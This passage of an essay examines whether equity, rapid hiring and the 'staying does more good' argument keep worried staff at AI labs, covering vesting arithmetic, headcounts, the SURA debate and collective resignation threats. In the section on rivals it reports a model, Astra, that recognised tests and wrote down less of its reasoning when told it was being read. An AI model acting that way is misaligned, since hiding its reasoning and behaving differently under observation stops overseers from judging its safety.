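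However, the rise also increases the value of the shares the engineer keeps. At month 24 the vested shares are worth $1,992,000 too. If the engineer sells half of them for about $1 million, resigning would still mean losing the 24,000 unvested shares. But the engineer can now pay for several years without a salary, and the second $2 million probably matters less than the first.

The example also has to account for falls in the share price, which dropped as low as $80.01 in the weeks after the listing. Someone who joined shortly before November has gained little or nothing from rising prices. The employees with the most to lose are those who joined before 2026 and still have most of their grant to earn.

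Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so at least four in five had joined in the previous 21 months. On a four-year vesting schedule, they all had more than half of their first equity grant unvested when the company listed.

### Departures around the sales

If money keeps staff from leaving, more of them should leave once they have had a chance to sell their shares. The timing of OpenAI's 2024 departures fits this. The share sale pending in November 2023 was due to go ahead after Sam Altman's return, and Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had all left or resigned by mid-May. But OpenAI also lost its safety-minded directors in those six months, so the leavers' complaints could also explain the timing. Kokotajlo was also prepared to lose the shares he had already earned, under the exit terms of the time,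 which would be odd if he had been waiting to sell.

The timing of Anthropic's April 2026 sale doesn't match the known resignations over safety. Mrinank Sharma left two months before the sale, Shaya Zarkesh left about four months after it, and Jacob Coxon probably hadn't joined yet. Former employees could also take part, so Sharma may not have lost the chance to sell by leaving early.

No wave of resignations was reported in the first two weeks after the listing, but this is a poor test of whether money keeps staff from leaving, because most employees could sell only a tenth of their shares by then. Better tests will come in 2027. The 35% window opens after the annual results, and the largest release of restricted shares, about three billion, comes after the next quarter's results or on 17 May, whichever is earlier. If many people resign soon after those dates, money was probably keeping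 some of them. But many would be leaving to travel, retire or start companies, so the rise would be evidence about safety only if resignations over safety increased by more than the others.

A proper test would also need monthly counts of departures for periods with and without a sale. Neither company is known to have published them. The remaining evidence comes from a small number of named people, who may not be typical because the press hears about people who have something to say.

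The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that earlier researchers who quit over safety, especially at Google, had typically worked at their companies for years and had already vested. We would expect this if unvested equity kept staff from leaving, but it doesn't show that these researchers waited to vest before quitting, since anyone who stays for years at such a company has vested shares.

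### People who left money behind

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, when its shares cost between $3.00 and $5.61, and left around the end of August 2026, after the price had reached $58.90. If he was on an ordinary four-year schedule, he gave up more than half of a grant whose value had risen at least tenfold. He also left about three months before the listing, which he must have known was likely. The size of his grant isn't public, so the amount he lost is unknown.

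In a better-known case, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, which Axios reported was two months before any of his equity there would have vested. On the schedule in the worked example, staying those two months would have secured only an eighth of his shares, and the rest would have taken another three and a half years to vest. By leaving, he gave up the whole grant. He said the financial cost had barely figured in his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

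But he also owned shares in OpenAI, and he hasn't disclosed how many. At Stanford University on 9 November, Robert Reich, a political scientist, asked him why he hadn't given them up. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that he agreed they were "blood money" but said he liked money. He added that he would donate the proceeds if he thought it would change anything. After people ridiculed him online, he pledged the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations, without saying which. He therefore had something to fall back on when he resigned in September. That may have made it easier to leave Anthropic, though many of his colleagues with valuable shares of their own have stayed.

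He had said earlier that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he didn't mention OpenAI, whose shares could rise if the public came to see the technology as powerful. Yet he attacked both companies and called for political action to slow them down. That would probably reduce the value of his stake, so it seems unlikely that he was trying to protect it.

### Pledges to give the money away

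Some Anthropic employees have promised to give their wealth away, so they would seem to have less financial reason to stay. A Wall Street Journal analysis, cited in Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), found that at least 50 current and former employees had signed a public pledge to donate at least 10% of their income for the rest of their careers. They include Evan Hubinger and Coxon, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). Fifty people is under 1% of the present staff, but about half the workforce takes part in a programme in which the company matches employees' donations with additional shares.

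The seven founders have promised much more, saying they will give away 80% of their shares, which were worth about $112 billion at the listing price. These pledges aren't legally binding. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reports that the company said about a fifth of its stock would go to public benefit, counting pledges by founders and employees and a new company fund. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each founder can sell or give away up to 98% of their stock before losing a vote in the share that controls the company, so they could keep their pledges without losing that vote. Each also planned to sell about $250 million of shares at the listing, and Dario Amodei raised about $280 million.

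OpenAI agreed only in November 2025 to let current and former staff donate their shares to charity, after years of not allowing it had frustrated them (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*).

A pledge to give money to charity doesn't clearly weaken equity's influence on whether someone stays, and it may strengthen it. If the engineer in the example had promised half of everything to charity, leaving at month 24 would cost those charities about $1 million at the listing price, before any matching. Someone who keeps all their pay can decide they have enough, but a donor who thinks every extra million could save lives or pay for safety research has a moral reason to stay until the last share vests. So a pledge is decent evidence that its signer isn't simply greedy, but very weak evidence that the shares don't influence whether they stay.

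### What the shares could be doing

Shares could make staff afraid to leave and lose them, shape what staff believe, or make staff rich enough to leave. These effects depend on different parts of a person's holding.

The fear of losing shares applies only to unvested ones. Based on the arithmetic, this fear is a plausible reason for most of Anthropic's staff to stay. Kokotajlo, Zarkesh and Coxon show that it doesn't stop everyone, but we can't tell from three well-known cases how many others it has stopped.

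Staff's freedom to leave depends on having vested shares they can turn into cash. Coxon's OpenAI stake fits this, as does the pattern of people leaving after years of service. But equity can then explain any outcome, since shares can be used to explain both why people stay and how they can afford to go. To be testable, the explanation has to specify beforehand which shares should matter. People with large unvested grants and little cash should be least likely to leave, and people who have sold many shares and have little left to earn should be most likely. Companies could check this in their own records, but outsiders can't.

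The belief effect is the hardest to see. Someone whose wealth depends on a company may come to think that it is safer, or does more good, than it is. The blogger and software engineer Antonin makes a blunter version of the charge in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (2026). He asks engineers why they still work for the labs, and tells those who stay for the salary to admit it instead of making excuses. He has no evidence about lab staff, and he is asking people to admit a motive they know about, whereas someone whose belief was shaped by financial interest would think it was an honest opinion.

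The evidence counts against the idea that owning shares simply blinds staff to the danger. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger while still working at Anthropic, and Coxon criticised OpenAI while holding its shares. Shares might still influence whether staff believe the world is better off with their own company leading. Zarkesh lost much of that belief after he left Anthropic. If he kept his vested shares, he still had a financial interest in the company at the time, so his colleagues' views may have influenced him more than the money did.

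Public evidence isn't enough to tell whether staff stay because they fear what they would lose or because they agree with the company. The share releases of 2027 should help a little. If worried employees can then afford to leave and have little left to earn, but stay anyway, they probably have some reason other than money.

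## How hiring changed the staff

Staff who worry about safety may also have become a smaller part of the workforce. Most current employees joined after ChatGPT made the industry famous, when a job at the labs promised high pay and prestige. If they care less about the companies' original purpose than the early employees did, a protest over safety would have less support, whatever anyone's shares were worth.

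### Headcounts

Anthropic's growth is the best documented. It had around 40 people in 2022, and Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, gave figures of 85 and then 300 for 2023. The counts for the end of 2024 and September 2026 come from the company's filing for its share sale, as reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. IBTimes UK reported that headcount grew by about 170% in the year to 30 September 2026, which implies around 1,960 people a year earlier. Some press reports in November 2026 still gave a figure of 2,500, but the company's count in its filing is better evidence.

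According to Pasricha, OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 by that autumn. Tetley (2026) relayed a Financial Times report, based on two unnamed sources, that the company had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. No later count appears to be public.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | About 40 |
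| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | No figure | About 940 |
| September 2025 | No figure | About 1,960 (calculated) |
| March 2026 | About 4,500 | No figure |
| September 2026 | No figure | About 5,300 |

Google doesn't appear to publish a headcount for DeepMind. The 200 or so employees who signed the letter against military contracts in May 2024 were 5% of its staff, so it had about 4,000 people then. Some of its growth came from a 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group.

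At most about a sixth of OpenAI's staff in March 2026 were there for the November 2023 letter. More than six in ten of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had been there for less than a year. If Anthropic hired at a fairly steady pace, about two in five of its September staff joined after it narrowed its promise to pause in February. Those people may fear AI as much as anyone, but they took the job after that change, so they have less reason to feel betrayed.

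### What the new people do

None of the three labs is known to publish a breakdown of its staff into research, safety and commercial roles. The closest substitute is a description of OpenAI's hiring plan. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, most of the new posts were to be in product development, engineering, research and sales, and the company also wanted specialists to help business customers use its tools. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) linked the plan to a push to sell to businesses, where Anthropic had been winning customers. In October, *OpenAI poaches another SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business* (Arroyo, 2026) described a run of sales hires from Elon Musk's AI companies.

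The only figure for safety staff is Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people at OpenAI worked on AGI safety before the departures of 2024. That was about 4% of its staff in late 2023, so specialists in the long-term dangers were already a small minority before most of the hiring. Mission-focused staff are a broader group, because an engineer or a recruiter may also have joined for the mission, but nobody has counted them.

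Anthropic's senior managers have become more varied too. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) included Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, and Rahul Patil, who came from the payments company Stripe. Patil took over as chief technology officer from Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, and now runs all of engineering. The list also included Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI over safety. A career at Stripe isn't evidence that someone is indifferent to AI risk, and Daniela Amodei worked there before she joined OpenAI.

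### The dilution argument

Invented figures illustrate the dilution argument. A lab has 150 employees, of whom 100, or 67%, are mission-focused. As it grows to 3,000 employees, it hires another 200 mission-focused people. Their number has tripled to 300, but they are now only 10% of the staff.

Suppose a threat to resign works only if two thirds of the staff sign it. At the small lab, the mission-focused employees can meet that threshold by themselves. At the large one, they need 2,000 signatures, so they must persuade 1,700 colleagues who joined for other reasons.

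Before a dozen people can resign together, they have to find one another, which is harder at the large lab even though it needs only 12 volunteers out of 300 instead of 12 out of 100. In a ten-person team at the small lab, a mission-focused employee can expect about six of the nine others to feel the same way. On a team of the same size at the large lab, the expected number is about one, and there is nearly a 40% chance that it is zero. Someone there who raises the idea of leaving with a randomly chosen colleague will usually pick a person who doesn't share the concern and might mention it to a manager.

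That calculation assumes the lab assigns these people to teams at random, which is unlikely. Those who care most about safety often ask to work on it, and thirty teams of ten could include all 300 of them. OpenAI's Superalignment team brought such people together, and its members still didn't resign as a group.

### Whether newer staff think differently

The argument also depends on newer staff being less mission-focused than early staff, and there is good reason to expect that they are. Someone who joined Anthropic when it had 40 employees was taking a chance on an unproven company, and an interest in its mission was one of the few reasons to prefer it to Google. By November 2025 investors valued it at $350 billion, so people with no view about AI risk also had strong reasons to apply. But some early employees of any start-up hope to get rich, and Anthropic's early staff have become rich.

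Anthropic tries to select for commitment. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* relays an Axios report that interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. In an unverified account on Blind, an anonymous app for employees, one person who described the process said they wouldn't be happy. Most candidates can guess the answer the interviewer wants. The question may still put off some people who find it absurd, and the rest learn that the company might one day do this.

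Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. He sounded more confident in 2025, when Meta was offering researchers enormous pay packages. He said Meta was trying to buy something that couldn't be bought, "and that is alignment with the mission". TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported this remark alongside research by the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

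Retention was also 78% at Google DeepMind, which did not have the same reputation for putting safety first, so high retention is weak evidence of commitment to a mission. SignalFire's figures cover only people hired before the boom, but they suggest that Anthropic's early staff mostly stayed, at least until 2025, and that new hires have outnumbered them without driving them out.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who talks to people at several labs, gives the most direct report of differences among Anthropic's staff. He finds that the company works hard on its safety culture and that the effort shows, especially among technical staff. But recent conversations convinced him that much of the company doesn't share that culture. He writes that some people expect to muddle through because they run things better than their rivals, and think all the problems are ordinary engineering ones.

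Mowshowitz distinguishes between kinds of employee but doesn't say when any of them joined. He also believes that controlling superintelligence is extremely hard, so he may count a colleague of Evan Hubinger's who is merely optimistic as lacking a safety culture. That colleague could have joined because of the mission and think that Anthropic is achieving it. But an optimist and someone who never cared are about equally likely to resign over safety.

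Former employees' accounts are mixed. Jacob Coxon worked at Anthropic for four months in 2026, when most of the staff had joined recently, and thought that its people understood what was at stake. Samuel Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned than junior ones fits the dilution argument better, but Anthropic hires many senior people from outside, so seniority is a poor guide to how long someone has worked there.

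The people who left over safety in 2026 were often fairly recent hires. Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh had each been at Anthropic for less than two years. David Robinson joined OpenAI in about the spring of 2023, during its first burst of growth. According to his former colleague Joshua Achiam, Robinson didn't arrive with opinions about existential risk and wasn't, to Achiam's knowledge, an effective altruist. Like Zarkesh, he seems to have grown alarmed after he joined. The dilution argument leaves out this kind of change because it treats people's motives as fixed when they are hired. But when most staff are new, we should expect many of those who leave to be new too, so these cases show only that recent hires can care enough to quit.

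### Objections to the argument

Hiring a thousand salespeople doesn't change how many employees know how to train a frontier model. If a walkout has leverage because the lab depends on a few researchers who are hard to replace, the share of all staff who would join it matters little. Growth weakens that leverage only if the new hires can do the same work. A lab that doubles the number of people able to run a large training project would be hurt less by losing half of them, even if all the new hires are just as worried about AI.

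Automation may make a walkout by ordinary engineers less of a threat. Mint reported from Anthropic's prospectus that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, in a document meant for investors, and the amount of code is a crude measure of useful work. If the figures are roughly right, Anthropic could probably keep going with far fewer engineers than it has. A walkout by the researchers who decide what to train might be a bigger threat, until the models can do that work too.

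The November 2023 letter, in which OpenAI employees threatened to leave, is evidence against the view that rapid growth prevents joint action. OpenAI's staff had roughly doubled in nine months, so about half of them, some 395 people, were newcomers. Only 23 employees didn't sign. Even if all 23 were newcomers, 94% of the newcomers signed, which means they were about as willing to threaten to leave as longer-serving staff.

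But they did so to bring back a chief executive, which a newcomer could want without ever having thought about AI risk. Hiring dilutes support for a cause only when new staff are less likely to share it.

Growth has also increased the number of worried staff. The July 2026 letter on pacing AI development had 533 signers from Anthropic on its launch day, more than the company employed at the end of 2023. Signing doesn't prove that someone is especially worried, but if even one in ten signers were mission-focused, that would be 53 people, several times the number who founded the company.

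The early employees can also best afford to resign in protest. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that 598 Anthropic employees, not counting the founders, would each hold at least $100 million in equity after the listing. Reuters, whose article ran in The Business Times, couldn't verify the estimate. Hill's chief executive said that someone who started early in a very junior role should do better than a senior person hired just before the listing. If the early staff are also the most committed to the mission, the people most likely to object are among the richest. They can't yet sell most of their shares, but people with that much coming could probably manage for a few months without a salary. Hiring thousands of less committed colleagues doesn't stop them from leaving together.

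The number of employees does matter in votes. Under the share structure in Anthropic's prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the company's directors, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule it. If the founders tried this, the outcome could depend on what ordinary employees thought, including those in sales. Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust would act as a safety body, so it isn't clear which side an employee worried about safety would want to take.

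### What would settle it

The labs could answer much of this from their own records, which show when each person joined and in what role, and they could publish the totals without naming anyone. An anonymous survey could cover why staff joined, how dangerous they think AI is and what would make them leave. Testing the dilution argument would require comparing people in the same job, such as researchers hired in 2022 and researchers hired in 2026. Otherwise a difference between researchers and salespeople could look like a difference between earlier and later hires. Repeating the survey every year would show whether staff often grow more worried on the job, as Robinson did.

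Outsiders could make a rougher test with the July letter, since most signers gave their names and many people list their start dates online. About four in five of Anthropic's staff at the time had joined since the end of 2024. If newer staff were as worried as longer-serving staff, about four in five of Anthropic's signers should have joined since then too. A much lower share would be the first solid evidence that newer employees are less worried, although some may have been more nervous about signing anything in their first few months. Nobody appears to have done this count.

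## The argument that staying does more good

Some people who fear advanced AI go to work at the labs anyway. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he wrote long reports on AI systems that might seek power or deceive the people who train them. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, as he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). A new recruit has no unvested shares to lose, so fear of losing equity can't explain his move, though the prospect of earning some might have influenced it.

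People already at the labs behaved similarly when Jacob Coxon resigned. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Another was glad that Coxon had, in effect, made the chat public. They agreed with him, but none is known to have resigned with him.

The usual defence of staying is that leaving would make things worse. It combines several claims that are not always consistent with one another: someone else would take the job, worried staff can influence the company, safety research is most valuable at a leading lab, and rival labs would carry on anyway.

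### Replaceability

In late November, Halberstadt (2026) argued in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that turning down an alignment job at Anthropic or Google DeepMind won't slow either company. He wrote that both have plenty of talented applicants, so the job will go to someone just as good who doesn't care whether AI destroys humanity.

A reader pointed out that this could be a reason to leave. If an equally good applicant would take the job, worried researchers can go elsewhere and lose nothing. Halberstadt replied that the replacement would be equally talented but would work on different problems. Someone who doesn't fear superintelligence would help get the current model ready for release, whereas someone who does would look for methods that might still work on much more powerful systems.

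The argument is much weaker for people who build models than for people who study their safety. Coxon worked on pretraining, where a replacement with no interest in extinction risk would presumably do much the same work, so neither his leaving nor his staying would do much good. Halberstadt admitted that his own reasoning seems to justify working on frontier research too, and that he had no clear-cut answer to this. He thinks that making models more capable is obviously bad, but that alignment work is borderline enough for his argument to justify it.

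The same reader doubted that safety staff are so easy to replace. In the reader's experience, some alignment jobs at the top companies go unfilled or go to people with serious weaknesses, which would give a strong researcher a better reason to stay. But the reader also thought that nonprofits such as METR and Encode are short of people too, and probably reduce the risk more per employee than most labs' alignment teams do. Halberstadt accepted that anyone who could get a better safety job outside the labs should take it. His advice was for people who, like him, would otherwise leave the field for ordinary software engineering.

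### Influence from inside

Halberstadt also thinks that people inside a lab can influence its decisions far more than people outside. There is some evidence of this from the week Coxon resigned. Six people told Isaac and Conger that staff were pressing top executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. Sam Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. But Coxon's very public resignation had prompted these conversations, so it gave the remaining staff some of their influence that week.

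Staff can only object to what they know about. In autumn 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI. It would have let the American government halt the training of a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary took a detailed case to one federal court, and any order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin complained that the company had promoted the draft in a way that made it hard for insiders or outsiders to object. After the draft leaked and drew criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part limiting states' powers. Wiblin still urged employees to speak up, because he thought the policy team would probably see reason if employees kept up the pressure.

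People with access also have to use it. Halberstadt's reader thought that most members of alignment teams don't speak up loudly, but that the few who do have a huge effect. If that is right, influence from inside is a good reason for those few to stay, but a poor one for quiet colleagues who hope to have influence later.

### Safety research at a leading lab

Much of the safety research at the labs is prosaic alignment, which means making models behave by improving the methods developers already use. As Halberstadt summarised the case for it, this work should at least let people safely use an AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that AI could then speed up research on aligning its successors. Anyone who believes this has a reason to work where the most advanced models are. Even at a lab whose managers care little about the danger, a handful of worried engineers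 might get some cheap safeguards adopted.

Critics reply that these methods probably won't work on superintelligence, and that they help the labs in the meantime, because a company has to make a model behave before it can sell it. Better-behaved models may also have fewer of the frightening failures that could persuade governments to act. *What just happened?* goes further, arguing that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade and helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety. The history of Anthropic's founders partly supports this, because some of their work on predicting how models improve with scale came out of OpenAI's safety team.

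Halberstadt considers the debate over whether alignment teams speed up the labs useful for independent researchers choosing a subject, but a misguided reason to resign from a lab. His conclusion about resigning holds only if labs can easily replace the people who leave. If alignment teams do speed up the labs, and some of their jobs are hard to fill, resigning would slow the labs a little.

### If rivals carry on

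Staff have reason to expect rivals to keep racing. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that in every week a company holds back, competitors can release better models and win customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first. She gives the example of OpenAI's Astra. About half the time, the model could tell that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

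Worried employees could draw opposite lessons from this. An Anthropic employee might decide that their company has to stay ahead of one that releases such a model, while an OpenAI employee might notice that the worried staff who stayed did not prevent the release. David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, resigned a month later.

### The dispute over SURA

In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published the post *Against SURA*, which began a long public argument. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Alexander used it for the view that worried employees should quit, whatever their role and however much better their company is than its competitors. People who hold this view also think that safety-minded companies should stop building more powerful AI, and safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict it, without waiting for others.

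Alexander most wants a pause that everyone agrees to, governments included, and failing that, one that the most safety-minded companies arrange among themselves, according to a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. But he thinks a global pause probably won't happen, and he wants to protect the fallback, which he calls Plan C. In Plan C, the labs that take alignment most seriously gain as long a lead as they can and use it to make their most powerful AI safe. They release that AI just before less careful rivals catch up. If the employees most worried about safety have all quit by then, the leading labs will have to do this without them.

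The argument depends heavily on his confidence in Plan C. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a very good version of Plan C would work more than nine times in ten. Someone who doubts that a lead of six to twelve months is long enough to align a superintelligence has much less reason to stay and prepare for Plan C.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, replied on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to much the same thing as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race. In both cases, people decide that they are the good guys and so should build the dangerous thing first. Buterin's deeper complaint is that Alexander used to recommend methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing doesn't favour people who are right, because a careless lab that believes it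 is careful will race just as hard. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his views.

Alexander answered with analogies. He votes for the Democrats as the lesser evil, although he thinks American party politics is vicious. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but not one country alone while its enemies keep theirs. Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what is wrong with the labs. He compares the labs instead to a Mexican militia that plans to overthrow the government before a drug cartel can, arrest the cartel and then restore democracy. In his example, a government that stopped the cartel's coup would surely arrest the militia too.

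The two men disagree about whether the better side is also a cause of the disaster. Ukraine's army doesn't put the whole world at risk by defending Ukraine, but a careful lab that builds a superintelligence it can't control may kill everyone, just as a careless lab would. Nuclear weapons are the closest analogy, because a country's own arsenal could help destroy the world. But a country can keep its missiles without launching them, while an AI company in a race has to keep building.

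In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving objects that Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends a limited pause in which one company publicly stops its capability research, on terms that suit its own teams, and moves the staff to alignment and products. If other companies don't follow, it resumes training. Such a pause avoids much of the harm Alexander fears, since the company keeps its people and need not fall behind indefinitely. Irving also disputes that a promise to pause if others do is always easier to get, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

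Neither side's argument requires every worried employee to quit. Someone who leaves with a clear public warning can help the campaign for a pause, as Coxon probably did, while doing little harm to a lab of several thousand people. Alexander's warning applies most strongly if hundreds of employees follow the same advice to leave. An individual employee has to judge the effect of one departure, which can be quite different from the effect of many.

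### One departure and twelve

Suppose 12 engineers, all worried, know how to run a lab's largest training projects. If one resigns, the other 11 cover the work and teach a successor, and the next model arrives a week late. If all 12 resign, nobody is left to teach the newcomers, and the model arrives 40 weeks late. Suppose also that each engineer who stays does as much good as a two-week delay would, for example by persuading managers to fix a fault.

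| Who leaves | Delay gained | Good lost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 1 week | 2 weeks | 1 week worse |
| All twelve | 40 weeks | 24 weeks | 16 weeks better |

Each engineer who considers only their own departure will correctly conclude that it would do harm. But if they all stay for that reason, they miss a gain of 16 weeks. Their separate calculations leave out most of the delay, which occurs only if nobody remains to teach.

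Alexander could object that a delay at one lab is worth less if its rivals carry on. If each week of delay counts as half a week, the walkout gains 20 weeks and loses 24. On those numbers even a joint resignation does net harm, so the argument for staying holds for the group as well as for the individual.

The argument is weaker against a conditional resignation threat. Suppose the 12 tell the lab that they will resign unless it delays the model by ten weeks for outside tests. If the lab agrees, nobody leaves, and the delay is worth five weeks after the same discount. If it refuses and they resign, the result is four weeks worse. They should therefore make the threat if they think the chance that the lab will agree is above four in nine (about 44%). Replaceability and lost influence count against the engineers only if the lab refuses. The group could also ask for the kind of pause that Irving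 describes, or for something that would not reduce the lab's lead, such as access for outside evaluators.

These numbers are invented, and a real group would have to guess its own. Managers who knew that the engineers expected a walkout to do harm might doubt that the engineers would really leave. Microsoft's offer of jobs dealt with a similar doubt in November 2023, but staff protesting over safety probably wouldn't have such an offer. A threat might also damage the trust that gives insiders their influence, and the company could dismiss the organisers before they had enough support.

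Halberstadt's advice fits this reasoning better than the title of his post suggests. He thinks that resigning on principle, especially together with colleagues, would probably influence the employer and the public far more than saying one could have worked there but thought it too dangerous. He recommends that people publicly state their red lines before joining a lab, so that friends can hold them to account. A red line is harder to move later if someone drew it before they had a salary and a team to protect. If several recruits published the same one, they would also know whom to approach when the company crossed it. But a pledge to friends can be as vague as a company's policy, and Halberstadt doesn't suggest a particular line.

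By late 2026, organisers were trying to make joint threats easier. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff was helping employees who wanted to organise, and Alexander, who opposed quitting alone, urged staff to form unions or less formal councils. Groups at two labs could then each promise to strike if their own employer adopted a dangerous technique, so neither company would have to fear that the other would go ahead. This might also avoid a legal problem. Isaac and Conger report that the companies feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down, and regulators look less closely at deals between unions. American law protects even two workers who act together over their working conditions, but they can lose that protection if they strike over a danger unrelated to the workplace.

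### Whether the argument is self-serving

The argument for staying invites suspicion because it justifies keeping a prestigious job, and the shares staff hold may already colour their judgement. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes people who want status and then persuade themselves that they must reach superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. It also describes others who sincerely want to help humanity and end up doing the same work. In its account, the two groups mix socially, so the sincere people also become reluctant to support efforts to stop superintelligence. The essay acknowledges that this is oversimplified and that most people fall somewhere between the two.

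Romero is kinder to the people who stay. He thinks some of them would rather do anything else, but go to work each morning because they believe AI will kill us without them. In his view, those who leave have realised that they were "useful idiots" instead of the good guys. He is accusing people of poor judgement, not greed, and sincere people can make that mistake.

One reply is that a convenient argument can still be true. The argument also persuades people who have no lab salary to defend. Alexander doesn't work at a lab, and Halberstadt's alternative to an alignment job is ordinary software work. This is only a partial answer, because outsiders with friends at the labs can pick up the same beliefs from them.

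People's actions once staying stops working are better evidence of their sincerity. Alex Turner spent months trying to change Google's Pentagon contract from inside DeepMind, and resigned when the company signed it anyway. Neel Nanda stays there on the condition that his own work directly reduces the risks. That is a real condition, but only he can judge whether he has met it. A published red line would be easier for others to check.

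People who stay only because leaving alone is pointless should be willing to join a conditional threat to resign together. Anyone who refuses must have another reason, which might be money, fear of dismissal, doubt that the others would keep their word, or a belief that the company's decisions are broadly right.
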